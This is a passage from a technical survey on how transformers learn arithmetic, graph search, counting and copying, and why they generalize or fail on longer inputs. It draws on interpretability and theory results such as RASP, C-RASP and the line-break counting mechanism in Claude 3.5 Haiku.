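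A model can also contain information about the right answer while giving a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, which writes numbers one digit at a time and makes most of its mistakes in the first digit of the answer. On a test set in which half the answers were wrong, probes on activations from the last few layers predicted both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Other probes predicted whether the model would be right, also with over 90% accuracy.

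The evidence suggests that the probes did not do all of the addition themselves. The input digits were already readable at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct answer became readable only in much later layers. The probes may still do an easy last step, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

Probes trained on bare sums also detected errors in the steps of written solutions to word problems, with about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues used one of these probes to flag 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong, and asked the model to redo them. With the best wording of that request, the model corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones unchanged.

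## Finding a path in a graph: the effect of shortcuts and graph size

Addition follows the same steps for every input, but a model finding a path through a graph may need to look several steps ahead before choosing the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* to isolate this difficulty. Several separate paths, called arms, leave a central node. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between those two nodes.

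Suppose the central node is 5, the goal is 8, and the edges are

1→8, 3→6, 5→2, 9→4, 7→1, 5→3, 2→9, 6→0, 5→7.

The three arms are 5→2→9→4, 5→7→1→8 and 5→3→6→0, so the answer is 5, 7, 1, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only one edge leads to 8 (from 1) and only one leads to 1 (from 7).

Under teacher forcing, the usual way to train language models, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one.

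| Correct nodes so far | Next node | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5→2, 5→3, 5→7 |
| 5, 7 | 1 | 7→1 |
| 5, 7, 1 | 8 | 1→8 |

After the first step, the model can copy each node from the edge list, much as an induction head copies from earlier text. It soon predicts these nodes perfectly, so they stop contributing to the loss. The remaining loss comes from the choice between 2, 3 and 7, where partial progress doesn't help. A model that traces 8 back only as far as 1 still has to guess, so it gets almost as little signal from the loss as a model learning parity.

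### Changing what the model has to predict

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and the state-space model Mamba from random weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn at random from 100 numbers. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random, scoring 48–50% with two arms, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten. The less compute-intensive models showed no grokking when trained for up to 500 epochs.

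To check that the models were copying, the researchers supplied a random first node, such as 3 in the example. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end in at least 96% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

They then changed the task in three ways. They trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node of the path. They replaced the correct answer in the model's input with identical placeholders, so it had to predict the whole path with nothing to copy. And they had the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. The table shows its accuracy on new graphs, counting the central node as part of each arm.

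| Graph | Ordinary training | First node only | Placeholders | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Writing the path backwards removes the difficult choice and also worked for the two smaller models, except with 20 arms. Placeholders were less reliable, helping the small transformer only on the easiest graph and never helping Mamba. When placeholders worked with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it learned to trace the path backwards internally.

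Copying uses up the training signal from the later nodes, which could have taught the model to work backwards. The "first node only" results show that copying does not directly interfere with learning the first node, since the model still fails when there is nothing to copy. Without the signal from the later nodes, the model has to learn several steps at once. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and one wrong operation makes the final answer useless. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the search would be much shorter for a model biased toward repeating the same operation at every step.

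### A solution that training does not find

The architecture cannot be why ordinary training failed on the graphs where placeholders worked. On those graphs, GPT-2 Large found the first node in a single forward pass, before it had any other part of the path, so weights that can do this exist. As with multiplication, ordinary training doesn't find them. The success of backward writing is weaker evidence that such weights exist, because the model then needs to trace only one edge per pass. For arms of 20 nodes, the experiment doesn't show whether the model could find the first node in one pass, since a fixed number of layers also limits how many steps it can take.

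These limits don't apply to a model that can write out its reasoning, because it can write the path backwards first and then reverse it. Bachmann and Nagarajan also did not test very large models.

The order of the input also matters. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained a six-layer transformer on two million graphs with arms of five nodes. With the edges in random order, none of 11 runs succeeded for any number of arms from two to five. Frydenlund then kept each arm's edges together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. Every run succeeded with two arms, but 36% did with three, and 9% with four or five. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. When the question came first but the edges were shuffled, all runs failed again.

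The model could copy the later nodes in all these versions, so copying does not guarantee failure. It seems to cause failure when the arms are also hard to reconstruct. Keeping the edges in order makes the task much easier, though, because the input then shows which nodes belong together.

Other studies kept the shuffled edges but changed how the model trains. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success on star graphs when models learn to predict several future tokens at once. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. On graphs with five arms, ordinary models stayed near 20% accuracy, while standard diffusion models came close to 100%. Training the diffusion models was unstable, however, because only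 filling in the path backwards from the goal gives a reliable signal. Models that did not learn this order early could end up guessing the first node, as ordinary models do.

### Training graphs that block shortcuts

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, avoided the copying problem by asking the model only for the next node on the path. Their graphs could branch and rejoin, but following the edges never led back to an earlier node. Simple logical proofs have the same structure. Suppose Alice is a mammal, mammals are warm-blooded and have fur, warm-blooded animals can shiver, and animals with fur shed. The next step in proving that Alice can shiver is "Alice is warm-blooded", because "Alice has fur" leads only to "Alice sheds".

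They measured difficulty by the lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest other path from the start, whichever is shorter. A search can stop once it reaches the goal or has ruled out all the alternatives. In the example, both paths have two steps, so the lookahead is 2.

Finding a path in a random graph seldom takes much search. With 41 nodes, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. A model trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some examples of this. Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" graphs.

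1. They chose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and made a path of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. They attached other paths of at least L edges to the start, so that no wrong path ended early.
3. The start was now the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node had exactly one. To remove these clues, they added a path leading into the start and extra nodes with up to three incoming and three outgoing edges.
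4. They relabelled the nodes at random.

A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million balanced examples was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. When training was limited to lookaheads of up to 12, the model also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on star graphs, and it did reasonably well on the balanced ones. GPT-2 Large, by contrast, failed to learn the first node by itself. Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many different graphs, and some had short arms, which may have let the model learn easy cases first. Their model could also attend to tokens on both sides, but this alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Frydenlund's shuffled task remained unsolved even when the part of the network that read the graph could do the same.

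### Growing sets of reachable nodes

To work out how the balanced model searches, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a circuit for each of 2,000 inputs. Starting at the last layer, they set each attention weight to zero or to a large value and marked it as important if this lowered the score of the model's answer. They did the same for earlier layers, where they also marked weights that affected the important weights in the last layer.

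Next, they tested what information each important link depended on by replacing one node's label with an unused one, or blanking one position, and checking whether the match between query and key changed. Finally, they worked forward from the input, keeping a link only if earlier links could have supplied the information it needed and its output could reach the answer.

The circuits are consistent with an algorithm in which each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, a node copies the set stored at one of the farthest nodes in its own set and merges the two. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, A's set after one layer is {A, B} and C's is {C, D}. After two layers, A has added B's set to get {A, B, C}, and C has {C, D, E}. In the third layer, A adds C's set, which includes E. The distance each node's set covers can therefore double with each layer, as the number of actions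 covered does in the associative algorithm for permutations. The model could also search backwards by storing, for each node, the nodes that can reach it.

This algorithm explained almost all inputs for the trained models, but the same analysis did not find it in a model with random weights. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so they did not need to double the distance each time. This may explain why the model trained up to a lookahead of 12 failed above 14. The circuits show which information guides attention, but a stronger test would be to replace one stored set with another and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Saparov and colleagues allow that the models may use other rules alongside this algorithm.

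### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

The algorithm became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on 236 million examples, with 14 runs for each maximum graph size. The share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Insufficient depth is an unlikely cause, since eight layers could cover more than 100 steps if the distance doubled with each layer.

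Larger models didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a partial solution sooner, but model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed for the full solution. Results were similar for decoder-only models with a more modern way of encoding positions.

Having the model write out its steps helped only partly. In one format, the model continued a depth-first search. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. In the other format, the model first chose a visited node that still had an unvisited neighbour, then chose the neighbour. This task also became harder as graphs grew, and larger models did not help.

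Small transformers can carry out such steps in principle. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds paths in trees by writing them out one step at a time. The difficulty that Saparov and colleagues found therefore probably lies in training. They conclude that scale is unlikely to produce robust search under standard training, but they tested only small models and acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that starts with easier graphs, might succeed.

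The graphs in the training data can also determine whether a model learns to search at all. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether transformers can learn to tell if two nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task for graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, which is nine steps for two layers. The diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the exact algorithm, while those above it push the model towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. When they left graphs above the limit out of training, both the simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

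### Climbing a tree from the goal

Another small transformer learned a slower search method, moving back from the goal one edge per layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained the model on 150,000 binary trees with 16 nodes each. It had six layers with one attention head each. Its task was to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf (a node with no children), and it got 99.7% of unseen trees right.

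The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end, and copies the goal to the position where the model predicts the next node. In each later layer, the attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. With the edges 7→1 and 1→8 and the goal 8, one layer would retrieve 1 and the next would retrieve 7. Five of these later layers can therefore trace a path back through five edges.

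To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only retrieves that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on the model's predictions when the goal was up to four steps away and very little at five, but changed them significantly beyond that. This merging resembles the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found, although their model combines sets for all the nodes throughout.

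As a fallback, the last two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves. The path to a goal more than one step away can't go through a leaf, so this narrows the choice without any search. The model was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covered only inputs that list the edges nearest the leaves first. Preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

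This model learned by teacher forcing on complete paths, the method that fails on path-star graphs. One likely reason it succeeded is that a tree has choices at many distances from the goal, so the model can learn to choose when the goal is one step away, then two, and so on. In a path-star graph, the only choice is always a full arm's length from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

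### Searching a memorized graph

In all these experiments, the graph was in the prompt and changed from one question to the next. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead had each model memorize a single large path-star graph. In some training examples, the model received a node and had to name a neighbour, which taught it every edge in both directions. In others, it received the end of an arm and had to give the path from the centre. For the arms held out for testing, the model saw the separate edges but never a whole path.

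Transformers and Mamba models learned this task on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. They succeeded even when their only training on paths was to predict the first node, on 75% of the arms. Accuracy on the remaining arms was as high as 100%, and far above chance on the harder graphs. The models failed as before when given much smaller graphs in the prompt.

If the model stored each edge as a separate fact, it would have to trace up to ten edges back from the goal, with no training on the steps in between. But training had moved the embeddings of nodes on the same arm closer together. Suppose that in the three-armed example the goal, 8, has the vector (1, 0.1), and the central node's neighbours have these:

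| Node | Vector | Dot product with the goal's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 |
| 2 | (−0.4, 0.9) | −0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.8) | −0.58 |

The model can choose 7 with a single comparison, without tracing the path. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings so that training could not rearrange them, the models failed to learn the path task.

The same arrangement by arm appeared when the models trained only on edges, without any path questions. Further training on just the first node then gave high accuracy on unseen arms. Ease of learning doesn't explain the arrangement, since on a tiny graph a plain table of edges could form in two training steps, while the arrangement by arm took about 100. In a simpler network, the researchers found that it arises because training tends to favour broad patterns in the graph over individual edges, but they have no full explanation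 for transformers.

A model that memorizes a graph can learn to arrange the nodes by arm over the course of training, but the arrangement is useful only for that graph. When the prompt contains a new graph, the model has to work out during the forward pass which nodes belong together.

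## Counting and copying: which skills carry over to longer inputs

A network asked to count from 2 to 5 should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end marker. If every training example contains exactly 50 numbers, the network can fit the data equally well by stopping at the number given in the prompt or by stopping after 50 numbers. The second rule is a shortcut that fails at other lengths. Perfect accuracy at the trained length is therefore no evidence that the network learned to count, so researchers use length generalization to test for a general procedure.

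Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers to count. Networks trained on only one length did not generalize at all, but those trained on every length up to 50 could count almost perfectly in sequences as long as 100.

Networks can also fail on longer inputs because those inputs contain positions that never appeared in training. Many transformers add a learned vector to each token to mark its position, so a network trained on only the first 50 positions has an untrained vector at position 80. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several examples into each training input and shifting the starting point at random. In Liu and colleagues' state-tracking experiments, random shifts improved length generalization but did not make it perfect, so unfamiliar positions explain only some of the failures.

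### Copying with and without repeated symbols

To copy "a c d b", a network can use an induction head, which searches the original string for the symbol the network has just written and copies the symbol that follows it. If no symbol repeats, this works at any length.

Suppose the string is "x y x z" and the network has written "x y x" so far. The next symbol should be z. But x has occurred three times before the current x, twice in the original, followed by y and then z, and once in the copy, followed by y. A head that attends equally to these three occurrences gives y twice as much weight as z and wrongly predicts y.

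Matching the last two symbols solves this case, since "y x" occurs only once before and z follows it. But matching any fixed number of symbols fails on long enough strings, because runs of that length repeat. With two kinds of symbol, for example, there are only eight possible runs of three, so every string of 11 or more symbols contains at least one run twice. The network could instead copy by position, putting the fifth symbol in fifth place. However, the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string, so a string longer than those in training requires a distance that never occurred there.

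Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained to copy strings of up to 40 distinct symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, while networks trained on strings made up of two repeated symbols failed on longer ones.

### A programming language for transformers

Zhou and colleagues used RASP to predict which tasks would generalize. RASP is a programming language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one entry per token. Elementwise operations correspond roughly to MLPs, according to *Tracr* (2023). For example, multiplying each position index in "hello" by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. For each position, "select" chooses which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the entries there, as an attention head does.

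RASP's operations are enough to find the length of "hello". The program starts with the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and averages all five entries at every position, which gives 0.2. Applying 1/x to each entry then gives 5. The same program works for a word of any length. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

RASP also allows programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, with small whole numbers and very limited use of positions. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't halve a position or add two together. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in length if:

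- one transformer can solve the task at every length,
- the solution is a short RASP-L program, and
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

They tested seven tasks.

| Task | Simple RASP-L program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Trained up to 50: almost perfect at 100 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to 10: median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
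| Copying distinct symbols | Yes | Trained up to 40: perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained up to 35 or more: strong at 50 |
| Copying two repeating symbols | No | Fails |
| Addition | No | Chance level with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | Chance level with five or more extra tokens |

An eighth experiment compared the conjecture with a rival theory, that networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. The network was trained to classify whether all 20 bits of an input were 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. The rival theory predicts that the network will ignore those five bits. The shortest RASP-L program for the task searches the whole input for a 0, so the conjecture predicts that the network will check them. When Zhou and colleagues put zeros among the last five bits, the network classified every input correctly.

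### Turning failures into successes

If the conjecture is right, rewriting a task so that a shorter program solves it should help networks handle longer inputs. For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4+a3b7>b1a9". The network can then find the digits it needs by matching labels instead of calculating positions, and each carry goes to the next digit it writes.

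With labels, networks generalized to longer random sums in either digit order. But random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, and only the reversed format worked on sums with the longest possible chains, such as 381 + 619. In that format, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly. The normal order also has a RASP-L program once the digits have labels, but it is much longer. Networks generalized in that order too when the training data included carry chains of all lengths, which supports the condition about varied data.

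For parity, the network wrote a running result after each 1. The input 00110 became "a0b0c1d1e0", and the network wrote "+c-d+", where + means even and − means odd. All the networks trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit problems perfectly. But on the most-frequent-symbol task, writing out steps lowered accuracy and slowed training, because computing the chosen steps took a longer program than computing the answer.

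The conjecture is hard to refute, since failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and "short" has no fixed limit. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict how far a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large network starts with random weights that mix many computations together chaotically.

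### C-RASP and a proof about an idealized learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the conjecture with a claim they could prove. They used C-RASP (Counting RASP), whose main operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. C-RASP programs can add, subtract and compare these counts.

For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. A C-RASP program can check "( ) ) (" as follows.

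| Symbol read | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Are the closing ones ahead? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Number of "yes" answers so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final counts are equal, but one "yes" means the brackets are not balanced. Parity is different because C-RASP has no operation for checking whether a count is even. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program solves it, even one that can use repeating patterns of positions, such as every second position, and fixed short distances, such as the distance to the previous token. The same is true of a "flip-flop" task, in which the network must ignore one kind of symbol and report whether the latest other symbol was a b.

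Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each maximum length n, the learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity score among those that are correct on every input up to length n/2. The score includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on position alone. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct at every length up to n. This is because only finitely many algorithms have a score below a given limit, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

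A real network learns by gradient descent from a sample of inputs, and the theorem does not specify how long "large enough" is. It also does not prove that networks must fail on tasks outside C-RASP.

Huang and colleagues also proved that no transformer in the class covered by the guarantee can copy arbitrary strings or add arbitrarily long numbers. In these transformers, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of an input of length 2N to the second half is at most proportional to log N. Copying 1,000 random bits requires passing on all 1,000, whereas log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Long enough strings exceed the limit whatever the constant of proportionality.

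Their experiments covered eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The researchers trained networks on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Huang and colleagues had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The networks generalized to longer strings on those 13 languages but failed on the other four. The researchers chose each network's settings partly by its performance on lengths just above 50, so a typical network might not generalize as well.

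### Later tests and a counterexample

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure for deciding whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. The language of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" has one, but replacing "bbaa" with "aabb" gives a language that does not. Transformers' accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two languages.

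Yang and colleagues trained networks on 125 languages, using strings of length up to 50, and tested them on strings of length up to 500. The networks stayed almost perfect on the languages with programs but failed soon beyond the training length on the others. For each language, they chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 sets of starting weights to get five networks that were perfect at trained lengths, and highlighted the best of the five. This selection favored success, so the failures are more convincing than the successes.

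Other researchers now use the theory to make predictions about more practical tasks. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), for instance, derives its negative results by showing that checking some kinds of plan is at least as hard as parity or the flip-flop task.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample, the parity task restricted to strings with at most 50 ones. A C-RASP program can solve this task by listing the even counts from 0 to 50, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed, but they fail.

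Zetzsche and colleagues argue that the amount of training data matters. The program for "more than 50 ones" has to store only one number, which takes six binary digits, while the parity program has to distinguish 26 allowed counts. For two subclasses of C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. With a limit of k ones, that bound grows exponentially with k for parity but only polynomially for "more than k ones". In their experiments, models also generalized to longer inputs much better on tasks of the "more than k ones" kind. But these bounds are upper bounds, so they don't prove that parity needs so many examples. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that no computable bound on the training length exists for C-RASP as a whole.

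### Position encodings and random seeds

Results also depend on how a network represents positions. A C-RASP program can recognize even-length strings of a's only if it has information about which positions are odd or even, so the theory predicts that networks will succeed at this task with position vectors and fail without them. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) reports that networks trained on lengths up to 40, with position values drawn from a much wider range, were far more accurate at lengths up to 500 than networks with ordinary encodings.

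Networks with the same design can still differ in how well they handle longer inputs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers learned to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training when given the right data format and position encoding. But the results varied widely with the starting weights and the order of the training data. Neither affects whether a short program for addition exists, so the existence of such a program cannot by itself predict what a particular run will learn.

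Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applied the same layers more times to harder problems and improved length generalization on copying, parity and addition. The 321-parameter network that multiplied on a grid also took more steps on longer inputs.

### Borrowing length from a related task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked in *Extrapolation by Association* whether a network can learn to handle long inputs on one task by training on another. They trained six-layer transformers on short examples of a main task and longer examples of related tasks.

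| Main task | Trained up to | Related tasks | Trained up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Adding columns without carrying; marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Reversed subtraction | 32 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Recalling what followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and swapping upper and lower case | 16 characters | Each of these operations separately | 32 characters |
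| Depth-first search of a maze | 32 nodes | Shortest path through a maze | 64 nodes |

When trained only on the main task, the networks failed on inputs longer than those in training. When they were also trained on longer examples of related tasks, the best networks often did well on the main task up to the length of those examples. Seeing long inputs was not enough by itself, since longer examples of copying the first of two numbers did not help with addition, and longer examples of string reversal did not help with string copying.

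In the first pair of tasks, accuracy on additions longer than 32 digits remained low, so the network had extended its range only to that of the related tasks and had not learned to add numbers of arbitrary length. The method was also unreliable. With identical data but different starting weights, some networks transferred the skill and others did not, and accuracy on 17- to 32-digit additions rose and fell sharply within a single training run.

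Cai and colleagues used these fluctuations to look for a mechanism. At many checkpoints, they replaced the output of each of the network's 36 attention heads, one at a time, with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. Transfer was usually better when the two tasks relied on more similar sets of heads. The addition control showed no such relationship. For string tasks, overlap in the heads that mattered predicted transfer, but similarity in how the heads distributed their attention did not.

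This evidence is only correlational. Sharing heads may cause the transfer, or both may follow from some other change during training. Preventing the tasks from sharing heads during training would test this more directly.

The transfer was stronger with rotary position encoding than with no position encoding, although earlier work on single tasks had often favoured no encoding. Rotary encoding rotates query and key vectors so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. Pretraining on text and code also helped. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model SmolLM-360M on reversed addition and mazes, checkpoints from later in pretraining handled longer inputs better. The experiment doesn't show which skills from pretraining were responsible.

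### How a deployed model counts characters

Language models also learn to count from ordinary text. Many documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters, so a model must count characters to predict the line breaks, even though it sees only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

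In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach 46 and the word would fit.

A linear probe recovered the character count after the model's second layer with an R² of 0.985. That suggests that the counts lie along a straight line, but their average activations actually form a twisting curve in about six dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing huge vectors for the large ones. Attention heads can also rotate it, which they use to find the end of the line:

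1. The model represents the current count at the latest token, and the width of previous lines at their line breaks.
2. "Boundary heads" rotate one curve against the other, so that they attend strongly to an earlier line break when the current count is slightly below the width. Several heads respond at different distances from the end, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.
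3. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular directions, so a simple linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the curve. Removing those dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

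The character count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head in the first layer attends to the last line break for s tokens, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. It estimates the count by counting about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. If s is 5 and r is 15, the estimate is about 5 × 4 = 20 characters while the head attends to the line break, and about 20 × 4 = 80 once the line break is out of reach. Heads with different values of s and r combine to give a finer estimate, which the next layer improves.

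The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to make it fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line length had not changed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly related to code or used as separators.

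C-RASP assumes exact counts at any length, whereas the first-layer heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate counts over a limited range. Once a line break is beyond a head's range, the head's output doesn't show how far beyond it is. The study tested only line widths from 15 to 150 characters, so it doesn't show how well the model counts on much longer lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the character-count activations of a language model. The helix explained 69% of their variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The model may represent larger counts in another shape, so the poor fit doesn't show that it stops counting.
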